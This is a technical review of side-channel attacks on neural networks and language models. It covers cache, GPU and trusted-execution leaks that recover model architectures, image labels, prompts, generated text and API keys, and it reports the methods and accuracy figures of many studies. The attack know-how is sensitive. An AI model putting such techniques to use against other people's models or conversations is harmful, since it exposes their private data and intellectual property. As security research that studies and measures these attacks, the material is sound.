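DeepRecon, by Hong and colleagues, monitors functions in TensorFlow, and Cache Telepathy, by Yan and colleagues, counts calls inside a matrix library. Both attacks depend on software that many programs use. A developer can remove both targets by compiling the network into a program that runs only that network, which compilers such as TVM and Glow do automatically. *DeepCache* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reports that Amazon and Meta compile networks for Intel processors and that PyTorch has used compilation since version 2.0.

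### What compilation removes

A compiler generates new code for each layer and includes it in the finished program. No other program on the machine has a copy of this code, so the operating system has no identical pages to merge and Flush+Reload can't be used. The Prime+Probe version of Cache Telepathy doesn't need shared pages, but the attacker has to study the matrix library beforehand to know which cache sets to monitor. A compiled network doesn't call that library, and an attacker without a copy of the program can't study its code.

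Compilers, like some libraries, also fuse operations. A fused program can compute the convolution, add the bias and apply the ReLU for an output number before storing it. This removes the separate function calls and the memory writes and reads between the steps, so even an attacker who sees every data address sees only one pass over the data for the three operations.

Fusion depends on which layers are next to each other, and the compiler then tunes each fused operation for the processor. According to Liu and colleagues, the same convolution can therefore produce very different cache activity in different networks.

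### GANRED: matching one layer at a time

GANRED, an attack that Yuntao Liu and Ankur Srivastava published in 2020, uses Prime+Probe and needs neither shared memory nor access to the library's code. The attacker runs a network of their own, records its trace and compares it with the victim's. They try different settings for the first layer until the beginnings of the two traces match, then keep those settings and move on to the next layer.

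The name refers to generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates candidates and another judges them. GANRED's judge is just a formula, the root-mean-square error between the traces, according to Liu, Zuzak and colleagues, in *A Survey on Side-Channel-based Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*:

error = √( (1/N) Σ (vₜ − cₜ)² )

where vₜ and cₜ are the victim's and the candidate's measurements at time t, and N is the number of measurements.

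Working layer by layer takes far fewer comparisons than testing every complete design. With the 352 options per convolution that Yan and colleagues assumed, the 13 convolutions of VGG16 allow about 10³³ designs. Testing every option for one layer before moving to the next takes at most 13 × 352 = 4,576 comparisons. The work grows in proportion to the number of layers, according to the University of Maryland's *Work by Srivastava, Liu wins Best Paper Award* (2020).

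GANRED recovered the exact structure of AlexNet, VGG-11, VGG-16 and VGG-19, where earlier attacks had only narrowed down the possibilities. Its developers at the University of Maryland suggest that it may be more accurate because its traces reflect the network's overall use of memory. But all four networks are simple chains of layers, so these results don't show whether GANRED could find shortcut connections.

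GANRED can only choose from the candidates that the attacker tries. If the victim's layer has 100 filters and the attacker tests only multiples of 64, it will return whichever wrong candidate has the lowest error. With error-free traces, and memory laid out the same way in both programs, the attacker would notice that none of the candidates was right, because the right one would have an error of zero. In a noisy trace even the right candidate has some error, so a wrong candidate with a low error is harder to recognise.

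Liu and colleagues argue that GANRED won't work on compiled networks. GANRED relies on a correctly guessed layer behaving the same in the attacker's unfinished network as in the victim's complete one, but the compiler may generate different code for that layer in each.

### How DeepCache recognises compiled layers

DeepCache exploits the compiler tuning that defeats the earlier attacks. Both OpenBLAS and the compiler divide large calculations into blocks that fit in the cache. OpenBLAS uses fixed block sizes for a given processor and number format, but the compiler chooses them for each layer, so the pattern of memory accesses can identify the layer.

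Liu and colleagues give the example of a convolution with 128 input channels, 256 filters of width 3 and an output 14 pixels wide and high. The compiler splits the 256 output channels into 8 groups of 32 and each of the 14 output rows into two halves. The program works through 8 × 14 × 2 = 224 blocks of the output and makes a similar series of memory accesses for each. With 512 filters and the same block sizes, there would be 448 blocks.

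DeepCache describes a layer by the pattern within a block (LoopI) and the number of times the pattern repeats (LoopO). Both depend on the layer's settings, not on its weights or inputs. The attacker can therefore send the victim any input, even random noise.

The attacker records cache hits and misses in a table with one row for each round of Prime+Probe and one column for each monitored cache set. Two neural networks then process the table.

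An image-recognition network finds LoopI by treating a piece of the trace as a picture and reducing it to a short list of numbers, for example 128 of them. The attacker trains it beforehand on traces of layers that they compiled themselves. If F(x) is the list for trace x, the network estimates the probability that x came from layer i as

P(i | x) = exp(F(xᵢ) · F(x)) / Σₖ exp(F(xₖ) · F(x))

where xᵢ is another trace of layer i and the sum covers all the layers in the training batch. Training raises this probability for the correct layer and lowers it for the others. Two traces of the same layer differ because of noise and because they start at different points, so the network learns to ignore both.

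The other network finds LoopO by counting the boundaries between repetitions. It learns to compress and reconstruct the trace. Neighbouring rows within a pattern are usually similar, so the network reconstructs them well. It makes larger errors at the rare rows where one repetition ends and the next begins, and these errors mark the boundaries.

DeepCache then searches a database of known layers for the closest match to LoopI and LoopO. Each entry gives the layer's type, its settings and the order in which the compiler stores its weights. A convolution fused with a ReLU has a separate entry from a plain convolution. To cover a new kind of layer, the attacker adds its traces to the database instead of training a new classifier.

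Compilers rearrange weights so that the processor can load several useful ones at once. An attack such as CacheOut, which reads weights from leaked data, would recover the right numbers but could put them in the wrong places if the attacker didn't know the new order.

### Accuracy on the L1 and last-level caches

Liu and colleagues tested DeepCache on a desktop Intel Core i7-9700K. Their dataset contained 372 layers from 30 published image networks, and they excluded the victim models, VGG16 and ResNet18, from the training data. They compiled both victim models with TVM and with Glow.

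| Cache | Compiler | Network | Layer types | Layer settings | Weight order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | TVM | ResNet18 | 95.2% | 96.2% | 100% |
| L1 | TVM | VGG16 | 88.2% | 89.5% | 100% |
| L1 | Glow | ResNet18 | 94.4% | 71.9% | 71.0% |
| L1 | Glow | VGG16 | 81.3% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Last-level | TVM | ResNet18 | 95.2% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Last-level | TVM | VGG16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Last-level | Glow | ResNet18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
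| Last-level | Glow | VGG16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These percentages come from small numbers of layers. A score of 95.2% is consistent with 20 correct layers out of 21, and 81.3% with 13 out of 16, so one mistake changes the result by five or six percentage points.

The LLC gave better results in most of the tests, even though it is slower to probe and the attacker monitored only 64 of its sets. The exception was ResNet18 compiled with TVM, where accuracy was slightly lower for settings and weight order.

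To find out why the L1 attack made mistakes, Liu and colleagues used a tool that records a program's memory accesses directly. It lists which of the 64 L1 sets the program used in each group of 100 accesses, without measurement error. For some layers compiled with Glow, even this clean trace was nearly featureless because the program used almost every set all the time.

One such layer has a loop that runs 512 times and reads two new cache lines each time, 1,024 in all. The L1 cache holds only 512 lines, so the loop fills it twice. A real probe takes thousands of clock cycles, and by the time it finishes, the program may have replaced everything the attacker put in L1. The loop can't fill the 12 MB LLC, so its accesses still form a recognisable pattern there.

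Liu and colleagues attribute nine of twelve L1 errors to featureless traces. These errors come mainly from what the attacker chose to observe, not from noise, so repeating the same measurement would help little. Liu and colleagues used the clean traces for illustration and to investigate these errors but did not measure DeepCache's accuracy on those traces, so their results don't show how much better an attacker with noise-free traces would do.

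The choice of victims may also have helped DeepCache. It can only identify layers in its database, so a perfect score means the database already had a match for every layer in the victim. Published networks often reuse the same layers. VGG19, for example, uses the same convolution settings as VGG16 and repeats some of them more often. A network with unusual layer sizes would be a harder test.

Liu and colleagues reject GANRED because one convolution can look very different in two networks, yet DeepCache recognises a victim's layers from traces of other networks. Both can be true if compilers often, but not always, treat identical layers alike. The high scores suggest that compilers did this often enough for VGG16 and ResNet18.

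### From 10⁷ graphs to fewer than 100

DeepCache does not recover the connections between layers directly. Liu and colleagues estimate that N layers of known types allow N × 2^(N−1) graphs. They count 21 layers in VGG16 and 23 in ResNet18, which gives about 22 million and 96 million graphs.

Like Hong and colleagues, they then discard graphs in which the sizes don't match. For example, one convolution in ResNet18 turns 64 channels of 56 × 56 pixels into 128 channels of 28 × 28, so its output can't feed a convolution that expects 64 channels. This part of the network has seven possible connections and therefore 2⁷ = 128 combinations, of which only one fits the sizes.

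For the whole network, VGG16 has 16 possible graphs left and ResNet18 has 80. If all graphs are equally likely, the uncertainty falls from 24.4 bits to 4 for VGG16 and from 26.5 bits to 6.3 for ResNet18. VGG16 is a simple chain, so its 16 graphs probably include some with shortcuts between layers of matching size. DeepCache looks for convolutions, fully connected layers and pooling, but not for the additions where branches meet, so its results can't rule out such shortcuts.

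An attacker can also use sizes to correct mistakes. If a layer is a poor match for every database entry, the attacker looks through the closest candidates for one that fits the layers before and after it. Liu and colleagues could correct eight of eleven L1 errors this way, but a person had to check that the resulting graphs made sense. (They count twelve L1 errors elsewhere in the paper.)

### Caches on graphics processors

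Prime+Probe can also work on GPUs. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes the caches of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. Each group of compute cores has a private L1 cache, and all the groups share an L2 cache, which holds 50 MB on the H100.

NVIDIA offers Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) to let several customers share a GPU safely. MIG divides the hardware into as many as seven instances, each with its own cores, memory and part of the L2 cache. An attacker in one instance shares no cache sets with a victim in another, which rules out ordinary Prime+Probe. Gu and colleagues confirmed that reading and writing data in one instance never evicted another instance's data from the cache.

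They found a different connection between instances. A memory barrier is an instruction that makes a program finish its earlier memory operations before it starts later ones. On the H100, a barrier in one instance also affects the L2 caches of the others. NVIDIA's driver seems to issue barriers whenever a program launches a kernel, which is a function that runs on the GPU. To detect these barriers, the attacker times thousands of parallel reads that hit the L2 cache. Kernel launches in another instance make the reads about 0.7% slower on average. The timing of ordinary reads varies too much for the attacker to detect this slowdown reliably, but one special type of read has steadier timing.

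This gives the attacker a rough record of how often the victim launches kernels. It resembles the call sequence that DeepRecon records, but without the function names. Individual launches are also hard to separate, because a single answer from GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, involves about 19,000 launches, while the attacker takes 15,000 measurements in the three seconds allowed.

The record was still enough to identify the victim's model. Gu and colleagues collected 300 traces from each of 20 language models, using different prompts, and trained a classifier on them. Its F1 score, which combines how often its answers are right with how many of each model's traces it finds, was 94.28%. Like DeepRecon's decision trees, the classifier can only choose from models it was trained on. It also doesn't recover the settings of individual layers.

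The attacker can also estimate the length of an answer. A language model launches kernels more frequently while it generates text than while it reads the prompt, and each extra token adds to the generation time. For GPT-Neo answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the attacker determined the exact length 97.4% of the time. This works only if the model handles one request at a time. When it processes several together, the attacker may see when each answer ends but can't tell which prompt the answer belongs to.

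The results depend on the GPU generation. The attack also worked on the H200 but not on the older A100 and A30, where launching a kernel does not trigger barriers. NVIDIA told Gu and colleagues that its newer Blackwell GPUs have stronger isolation, which weakens the signal. The researchers could not test MIG together with NVIDIA's confidential computing because NVIDIA had not released the necessary driver.

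### Seeing GPU work from the main processor's cache

A GPU's activity can also show up in the main processor's cache. *GhostAccess* (2026) attacks systems with unified memory, in which the main processor and the GPU share one address space. According to Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) in *PolicySniff*, the attack identifies the architecture and size of another customer's model through the main processor's LLC, but they don't give its accuracy.

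Moving a multiplication to a GPU hides the library's loops from an attacker on the main processor, but under unified memory the GPU's work can still affect a cache that other customers share. Fu and colleagues describe identifying a model and its size, but not the dimensions of every layer.

Other GPU attacks don't use a cache. Programs on an undivided GPU normally take turns, so an attacker can time their own kernels to learn how long other programs' turns last. Fu and colleagues cite an attack of this kind, TIMESLICE-SANDWICH, that recovered network architectures with an F1 score of 94.40%. They used the same method to find out which of two approval rules an AI agent was following, and were right 94.17% of the time in their main test. When they divided the GPU and put the attacker and victim in different MIG instances, the attacker's timings no longer showed the victim's activity.

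Their attack worked because the victim's software ran each selected subnetwork of a mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its subnetworks for each token) as a separate piece of work. Fused software can hide which subnetworks were selected. Fu and colleagues profiled vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, while it generated text with fused kernels. All 360 steps launched the same series of 216 kernels. An attacker who recorded that series without error could count the steps but could not tell from the order of the kernels which subnetworks the model had used.

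## Recovering inputs and generated text

An input affects an exact cache trace only if it changes which addresses the program uses, not just the numbers stored at them.

A table lookup meets this condition because the input determines which row the program reads. Selective computation also meets it because the input determines which parts of the network run. Dense matrix multiplication does not meet it.

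Language models look up tokens in tables at input and output, and some also run only selected parts of the network. Ordinary image classifiers do neither, so they should leak little about an image apart from what the comparisons in layers such as ReLU and max pooling reveal.

### Image labels from call counts

Wang, Hafiz and colleagues inferred an image's label from the functions that TensorFlow called (*Stealthy Inference Attack on DNN via Cache-based Side-Channel Attacks*, 2022). They ran a copy of the victim's network on labelled photographs of flowers and used Flush+Reload to monitor up to 20 functions. For each network, they kept the few most informative functions, such as those for bias operations and for starting a convolution. They then trained a classifier on how often each function appeared in the trace, ignoring the order of the calls.

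The photographs showed five kinds of flower. One test was to determine whether a flower was a daisy, and the other was to identify which of the five kinds it was.

| Network | Daisy or not | Which of five |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet v1 | 99.0% | 75.6% |
| MobileNet v2 | 77.3% | 51.0% |
| DenseNet121 | 78.5% | 51.5% |
| DenseNet169 | 66.6% | 31.4% |
| VGG16 | 70.6% | 37.7% |
| VGG19 | 69.9% | 37.4% |

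Always answering "not a daisy" would be right 80% of the time if the five kinds were equally common, and only the MobileNet v1 result beats that. In the harder test, random guessing would score 20%, and the results for all six networks were better.

The MobileNet v1 result is hard to explain because the network runs the same layers for every image. Wang and colleagues describe the MobileNets as dynamic networks that adapt their architecture to the input, but developers fix a MobileNet's width and image resolution when they build it. An error-free count of function calls would therefore be the same for a daisy and a tulip, and would provide no information about the label.

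The measured counts probably contain timing information. A probe can detect one long call several times, so if a function's running time varies with the image, the number of detections can vary too, even though the matrix multiplication runs the same code. To avoid counting one call several times, Wang and colleagues discarded repeated detections that came too close together. For MobileNet v2, accuracy on the daisy test was 69.4% with no filter, 77.3% with a cut-off of 100 clock cycles and 66.3% with 200.

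Wang and colleagues do not identify a step whose timing depends on the image. Max pooling caused a similar leak in PyTorch, but MobileNet v1 has no max-pooling layers. The way they recorded the traces could also have contributed. If they recorded all the daisies together, for example, a gradual change in the computer's background activity would help the classifier recognise them. They do not report the recording order.

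In another test, the victim had retrained the network's final layers and the attacker did not know the new weights. The best score for MobileNet v1 was still 98.4%, so whatever the classifier detected does not depend on the attacker knowing those weights. The study is evidence that the measured traces differed between labels on one server running TensorFlow 1.10. It does not contradict the finding that matrix multiplication accesses the same addresses for every input.

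### Embedding lookups

The source of the leak is much clearer for language models, because the row the program reads from the embedding table identifies the token.

Gao and colleagues monitored one cache line from every row, tens of thousands in all. The prompt's lookups come in a short burst, while the answer's come one at a time, so the attacker can see where the prompt ends and knows the order of the answer's tokens.

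The generated tokens also come at regular intervals, about 100 per second in one test. A missed token leaves a gap of twice the usual length, and a false detection usually falls between two regularly spaced tokens. Gao and colleagues trained a language model to use these intervals to remove false tokens and fill in missing ones. They trained it on simulated traces, so they needed no access to the victim's model. On average, the recovered answers had a character similarity of 94.8% to the originals, meaning that 5.2% of characters would have to be changed, added or deleted to make them match.

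Prompts are harder because the program processes their tokens in parallel, which scrambles the order of the lookups. The attacker learns which words the prompt contains but not how they fit together. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" look the same. The problem gets worse with length, as the results for Llama-3.1-8B on five sets of prompts show:

| Prompts | Average length in tokens | Character similarity | Similarity of meaning |
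|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 12 | 91.4% | 99.0% |
| UltraChat | 19 | 89.5% | 99.2% |
| SIQA | 30 | 73.6% | 96.6% |
| ChatGPT-Roles | 48 | 72.3% | 99.0% |
| SQuAD2 | 180 | 33.2% | 94.3% |

The last column gives the cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of the two texts' meanings.

Twelve different tokens have 12!, or about 479 million, possible orders. If all are equally likely, the attacker needs another 28.8 bits of information to find the right one. For 180 different tokens, the attacker needs more than 1,000 bits. Grammar rules out most orders, and repeated words reduce the number further, but a long prompt still has many possible orders.

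A perfect attacker still faces this problem if the observation function reveals only the set of rows used in the burst. An attacker who sees every address probably avoids it, because the program normally copies each row to the buffer position that matches the token's position in the prompt. The destination addresses would then reveal the order even if the lookups overlapped in time.

Gao and colleagues partly solved the problem by giving a second language model both the unordered tokens and the recovered answer, since answers often repeat parts of the question. They counted an attack as successful if the reconstructed prompt was more than 77% similar in meaning to the original. In a survey of 100 people, most thought reconstructions above roughly this level captured the private content. By this standard, the attack succeeded on 99.9% of prompts.

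Much of that success came from the answers. In a separate test, Gao and colleagues tried to reconstruct prompts with and without each source of information:

| Information used | Character similarity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens only, unordered | 29.8% | 29.3% |
| Recovered answer only | 55.2% | 95.8% |
| Both | 76.2% | 99.7% |

The answer alone was nearly always enough to recover the prompt's general meaning. The prompt tokens mainly helped recover the prompt's actual words, including names that the model could not have predicted.

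When the models ran on the CPU, the attack worked against all ten programs that Gao and colleagues tested. With a GPU, it worked against nine. The exception, Hugging Face's Transformers library, did the embedding lookup on the GPU. Weiss and colleagues argue that the lookup usually happens there when the whole model fits in GPU memory. Gao and colleagues used each program's default settings, so their results are good evidence that this was not usual in early 2025.

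### Watching only part of the vocabulary

Adiletta and Sunar (2025), in *Spill The Beans*, also monitored embedding rows but checked only some of them, one after another. A language model uses so much memory that it soon evicts an embedding row from the cache. A short list of tokens misses most of the words in the text, but a long one takes so much time to check that a row is evicted before the attacker returns to it. The best compromise was around 200 tokens.

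Adiletta and Sunar used a list of the most common English tokens to recover up to 40% of the tokens in an answer from a single observation. These tokens probably make up much less than 40% of the content, because the most common tokens are words such as "the", "and" and "to". A token that accounts for one in 20 tokens carries about 4.3 bits of information, while one that accounts for one in 100,000 carries 16.6.

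The method worked better on API keys, which are long random codes that give a program access to an online service. The keys in the test consisted of hexadecimal digits and hyphens, which meant far fewer tokens could appear in them. The 250 most common tokens covered 86.3% of a key on average, but covered the whole key only 1.4% of the time.

In the actual attack, one observation typically revealed 80% to 90% of a key. To recover the whole key, the attacker needed it to appear repeatedly in the conversation, so that tokens already found could be replaced with new candidates. This took 18 exchanges with a list of 200 tokens and nine with a list of 400. An attacker with an error-free record of every row would need only one exchange. Tokens were missed because of limits on what the attacker could monitor, not because the lookups were ambiguous.

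Adiletta and Sunar ran the model on a GPU. They suspect that the lookups appeared in the main processor's cache because NVIDIA's unified memory keeps the GPU's data consistent with the main processor's. Gao and colleagues' findings suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the main processor did the lookups itself. Both groups attacked llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, and Gao and colleagues found in their tests that it did the lookup on the main processor even when a GPU did the rest of the work.

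### Expert selection

DeepSeek-V2 Lite is a mixture-of-experts model with 64 subnetworks, or experts, in each of 26 layers. It uses six experts per layer for each token. The token and its context determine which experts run, so a record of them contains information about the text.

There are about 75 million ways to choose six experts out of 64, so the choice could carry up to 26 bits per layer, or 680 bits across all 26 layers. Identifying one token out of 128,000 takes only 17 bits. There are therefore more than enough possible patterns for each token to have its own, but different tokens may still produce similar ones.

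*MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses different methods for prompts and answers. While the model processes a prompt, it groups the tokens by expert and runs the experts in turn. An expert that handles more tokens takes longer. The attacker estimates these times from the L1 and L2 caches, which each expert's calculations use in a recognisable way. From the times, the attacker learns how many tokens each expert handled, but not which tokens or their order.

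Ding and colleagues trained a classifier to use those numbers to identify the patient's illness in a medical prompt from 116 possibilities. On short, freely worded prompts, it was right 56.5% of the time, compared with less than 1% for random guessing. When every prompt followed the same template, it was right 99.9% of the time, because only the patient's details changed. For TinyMixtral, which has four experts per layer, accuracy on the freely worded prompts was below 10%.

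While generating the answer, the model processes one token at a time, so the attacker can try to find the exact experts used for each token. Flush+Reload is a poor fit because a single expert is larger than the cache, so by the end of a step the cache mostly reflects the last expert that ran. Ding and colleagues used a leak through memory management instead of the processor's cache. They had the operating system move a page of each expert out of memory, then timed how long each page took to read. A fast read meant that the model had already brought the page back.

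Ding and colleagues also tested the attacks with an exact record of the experts, taken from the model's own software. This is a rare direct comparison between a perfect attacker and a real one:

| Target | Exact record | Measured on the main processor | Measured on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness in a templated prompt | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Tokens in the answer | 93.6% | 92.8% | 82.5% |

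On the main processor, measurement errors made little difference. Most of the wrong tokens would have been wrong even with an exact record.

Accuracy depends on the classifier as well as the record. When Ding and colleagues trained their classifier on medical text and tested it on general text, accuracy fell from 93.6% to 67.8%, although the record was just as exact. The classifier had not seen many of the words before. A better classifier might therefore exceed 93.6% with the same record.

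Its mistakes were often plausible. For example, it changed "house mouse" to "home mouse" and the year 1999 to 1989. A reader would notice the first error but probably not the second.

Some programs skip individual neurons (the small units within a layer) rather than whole experts. Jo and colleagues use the resulting memory accesses to recover text from confidential virtual machines.

### Detokenisation and the six-bit limit

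The attack by Weiss and colleagues targets the detokeniser, whose table stays in the same place in memory while the program runs. It works on ordinary language models, regardless of where the embedding lookup happens.

The attacker shares the detokeniser's code with the victim, but not its table. Flush+Reload on the code reveals when the victim is about to convert a token. The attacker then uses Prime+Probe on all 64 sets of the L1 cache to see where in the table the victim looked. In a test, Flush+Reload detected 97.66% of 1.2 million simulated conversions, with no false alarms.

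The second step provides much less information. If the table starts at the beginning of a page and each entry takes up E bytes, then token number r falls into

set = ⌊((r × E) mod 4,096) / 64⌋

With 32-byte entries, token 4,217 maps to cache set 60. Token 4,216 maps to the same set because the two entries share a cache line. Token 4,345 also maps there because its entry is exactly one page further on.

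Suppose an attacker reads the set without error and learns nothing else. There are 64 possible readings, so each provides at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits. The two models that Weiss and colleagues attacked have vocabularies of about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens:

| | Phi-3-mini | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the vocabulary | 32,000 | 128,000 |
| Bits needed to identify a token | 15.0 | 17.0 |
| Most that one set can provide | 6 | 6 |
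| Bits still missing | 9.0 | 11.0 |
| Average number of tokens per set | 500 | 2,000 |

If all tokens are equally likely, as these figures assume, even an attacker with a perfect reading would identify the right token only once in 500 attempts for Phi-3-mini. Weiss and colleagues trained a classifier to identify tokens from single traces, and its accuracy was below 1%.

The six-bit limit applies only if the lookup affects a single set. A table entry may contain the address of the text instead of the text itself, so the program has to make a second read at that address. If the second read falls into a set unrelated to the first, there are 2,080 possible combinations of one or two sets, and an exact measurement could provide up to 11 bits. About 15 of Phi-3-mini's tokens would then share each combination. Weiss and colleagues kept the measurements from all 64 sets, so their attack could use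 this extra information where it existed.

### How context supplies the missing bits

Weiss and colleagues sorted tokens with similar traces into 64 groups instead of trying to identify each token individually. This turned each answer into a sequence of group numbers. They then trained a language model to translate these sequences into English, 32 tokens at a time. For later parts of an answer, the model also received its own reconstruction of the previous part.

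This can work because some tokens are much more likely than others in real text. Suppose the earlier words leave 16 plausible next tokens, all equally likely, so that identifying the right one takes only 4 more bits. If tokens are spread randomly over 64 sets, the chance that none of the other 15 shares a set with the right one is (63/64)¹⁵, or about 79%. In those cases, an exact reading of the set identifies the token, because the hundreds of other tokens in the set don't fit the sentence.

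The same reasoning applies to a whole passage. Thirty-two exact readings provide up to 192 bits. Identifying 32 random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 would require 479 bits, but text with 4 bits of uncertainty per token requires 128. Later words also help, because a wrong guess early in a sentence often leaves no sensible way to complete it.

Real traces contain less information than this. Weiss and colleagues assigned about 75% of traces to the right group. If the errors were spread evenly over the other groups, each trace would provide about 3.7 bits instead of 6. A model normally generates a given answer only once, so the attacker can't recover the missing information by averaging over runs.

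The language model still needs the traces. When Weiss and colleagues put all the tokens into one group, which removed all information about individual tokens, the success rate fell to nearly zero. The rate was highest with 48 to 64 groups.

### Plausible text and exact text

To measure success, Weiss and colleagues asked another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to compare each reconstruction with the original. They describe the successful ones as semantically equivalent. The table gives the range of success rates across two computers and two detokenisers:

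| Type of text | Victim model | First 32 tokens | Full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General conversation | Phi-3-mini | 55–62% | 84–87% |
| General conversation | Llama-3 | 26–45% | 57–75% |
| Medical advice | Phi-3-mini | 64–85% | 90–93% |
| Medical advice | Llama-3 | 34–52% | 60–81% |
| Computer code | Phi-3-mini | 85–90% | 88–96% |
| Computer code | Llama-3 | 50–82% | 49–87% |

Llama-3 was harder to attack than Phi-3-mini, which makes sense because four times as many tokens share each set.

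The standard for "equivalent" was loose. For general conversation, GPT-4.1-mini was instructed to accept a reconstruction that matched the original's topic, intent, structure, style or key points, even if it was partial or noisy. One accepted reconstruction was about cyanobacteria and fungi, when the original was about symptoms shared by fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome. Another changed "weight loss strategies" to "weight loss surgery".

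The lenient standard may also explain why full answers usually scored higher than their opening words, because a longer text gives the judge more chances to find a match.

Exact recovery was less common. In one of the better tests on general conversation, the attacker recovered 18.4% of the openings character for character, and in one on medical advice, 36.1%. These results are more worrying than the accepted paraphrases because the attacker recovered the private text itself.

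Even a perfect attacker would sometimes reconstruct the wrong text. When several sentences fit the same cache sets, the best guess is the sentence that was most likely beforehand, just as the best guess for an ambiguous network is the most conventional design. If the names of two drugs fall into the same set and both fit the sentence, the attacker will choose the more common one. The attacker will then be wrong about a patient who takes the rarer drug, and repeating the measurement won't correct the mistake.

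Context therefore helps least with details that are hard to predict, such as names, numbers and passwords. The preceding digits of a random API key don't help predict the next one. An attacker who monitors embedding rows can read the digits directly, but one who sees only L1 sets can distinguish the possible tokens only if they fall into different sets.

### What the detokenisation attack requires

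The attacker's program must share a physical core with the victim's. On Intel's consumer processors since the 12th generation, only the faster cores can run two programs at once, so the attack works only while the victim's program is running on one of those.

The victim's program must also keep running between the attacker's preparation and the private conversation. Restarting it moves the table in memory, and the attacker has to learn the patterns again.

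To learn them, the attacker sends the model prompts and records the traces of its answers. The attack on Phi-3-mini reached a success rate of just over 55% with 250 requests to repeat chosen tokens, which took about six minutes. Ordinary questions would attract less suspicion, but the attack needed about 7,650 of them, over roughly three hours, to reach 53%. Training the language models that reconstruct the text took up to six hours for the openings and four days for the rest.

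Most of the published results come from a partly artificial test. Weiss and colleagues recorded traces of individual tokens by running the detokeniser repeatedly, then strung them together to match existing texts. They also attacked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, live while it answered questions with Phi-3-mini. The success rate for the openings was 30.1%, compared with 61.6% in the corresponding artificial test. Weiss and colleagues attribute the drop to varying timings and imperfect alignment between the measurements and the tokens.

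## Exact traces from trusted execution environments

The operator of a machine can record some features of an inference almost without error, even when a trusted execution environment (TEE) hides the network's memory. The operator's software still assigns memory to the protected program and decides when it runs, so the operator can observe the program through page tables and interrupts. The resulting traces do not come from cache attacks, but they are the closest real equivalent to what a perfect attacker would observe. Researchers have used them to recover image classes, network weights, text and network architectures.

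### Page faults and single-stepping

The host system keeps page tables, which record where each 4,096-byte page of the victim's memory is. *Controlled-Channel Attacks* (Xu, Cui and Peinado, 2015) showed how the host can use these tables to observe the victim. The host marks a page as unavailable. When the victim next needs that page, the processor interrupts it and reports a page fault and the page's number to the host. The host records the number, makes the page available again and lets the victim continue.

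A cache attacker has to judge whether a read was fast or slow, and other activity on the machine can make that judgment wrong. A page fault either happens or doesn't, and the victim can't continue until the host handles it. *Inferring Fine-grained Control Flow Inside* (2016) therefore describes the page-fault channel as free of measurement noise.

Page faults provide less spatial detail than cache attacks. A page contains 64 cache lines, and a fault doesn't show which of them the victim used. Repeated accesses are also hard to detect, because after the first access the processor has stored the page's location and later accesses cause no fault. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a loop that counts the letters in a string. The loop's code fits on one page and the string on another, and the victim needs both pages at once.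 The host sees one fault for each page, whether the string has 5 letters or 50.

A host can cause more faults by keeping most of the victim's pages unavailable at any one time. According to *Preventing Your Faults From Telling Your Secrets* (2015), the host can cause a fault on nearly every instruction. But this doesn't help with a loop that keeps using the same two pages.

Single-stepping does help. The host uses a timer to interrupt the victim after each instruction and checks which pages the victim used. Spielman and colleagues explain that SGX-Step, a widely used research tool, sets the timer slightly short, so some interrupts arrive before the victim has completed an instruction, but none arrives after it has completed two. A marker in the page table shows whether an instruction ran, so the host can discard the steps in which none did. *CopyCat* (2020) used single-stepping to count the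 instructions a victim runs between consecutive page accesses.

The attacker's trace is then a list of pairs,

(p₁, n₁), (p₂, n₂), (p₃, n₃), …

where each p is a page of code and each n is the number of instructions that the victim ran there before moving to another page. If one pass through the letter-counting loop takes four instructions, the 5-letter string gives a count of about 20 and the 50-letter string about 200.

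| Method | Smallest unit the attacker can distinguish | Repeated accesses | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flush+Reload | One 64-byte line | One result per probe | Some |
| Prime+Probe | One cache set | One result per probe | Often many |
| Page faults | One 4,096-byte page | Only the first, until the host blocks the page again | Almost none |
| Page tracking with single-stepping | One page, with an instruction count | All | Almost none in the counts |

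A host can also combine page tracking with a cache attack. In TDXRay, Hornetz and colleagues tracked the pages that a language model's tokeniser used inside a confidential virtual machine, then used the cache to find which cache line it accessed within each page. *OTRO* (2026), which proposes a defence for tokenisers, reports that the reconstructed prompts were over 90% similar to the originals.

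Researchers have single-stepped not only SGX enclaves but also confidential virtual machines protected by AMD SEV and Intel TDX. *Obelix* (2025) explains that TDX tries to prevent this by letting a random number of instructions run after an interrupt. TDXploit overcame that protection. *Obelix* also states that nobody had yet proposed a countermeasure for AMD SEV or ARM's equivalent, CCA.

### Image classes from a full address trace

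In 2018, Grover and colleagues studied the worst case, in which the attacker sees the address of every memory access and wants to learn what kind of image a customer has submitted.

The attack uses the ReLU layers, where the program's memory accesses depend on whether a neuron's value is negative. The attacker locates the ReLU decisions by finding where the traces of two images diverge. The attacker can then turn any trace into a list of ones and zeros, with one entry for each neuron.

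To learn what these lists mean, the attacker poses as an ordinary customer, submits images and records both the traces and the network's answers. Grover and colleagues used up to 10,000 such images to train a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. They needed only the last ReLU layer, whose neurons are most closely related to the network's answer.

Using the ones and zeros, the attacker's classifier identified the digit 97% of the time on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and was right 71% of the time on CIFAR-10. The victim networks, which used the images, were right 99% and 79% of the time.

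Identifying one of ten equally common classes takes 3.3 bits. An accuracy of 97% means that the trace provides at least 3.0 bits, and an accuracy of 71% means at least 1.5. The mistakes can't come from measurement noise, because the traces are noise-free. However, the pattern shows which neurons are active but not how strongly, and a simple classifier may not use all the information in it. The CIFAR-10 result was also still improving as Grover and colleagues added training images, so an attacker who used more of them might do better.

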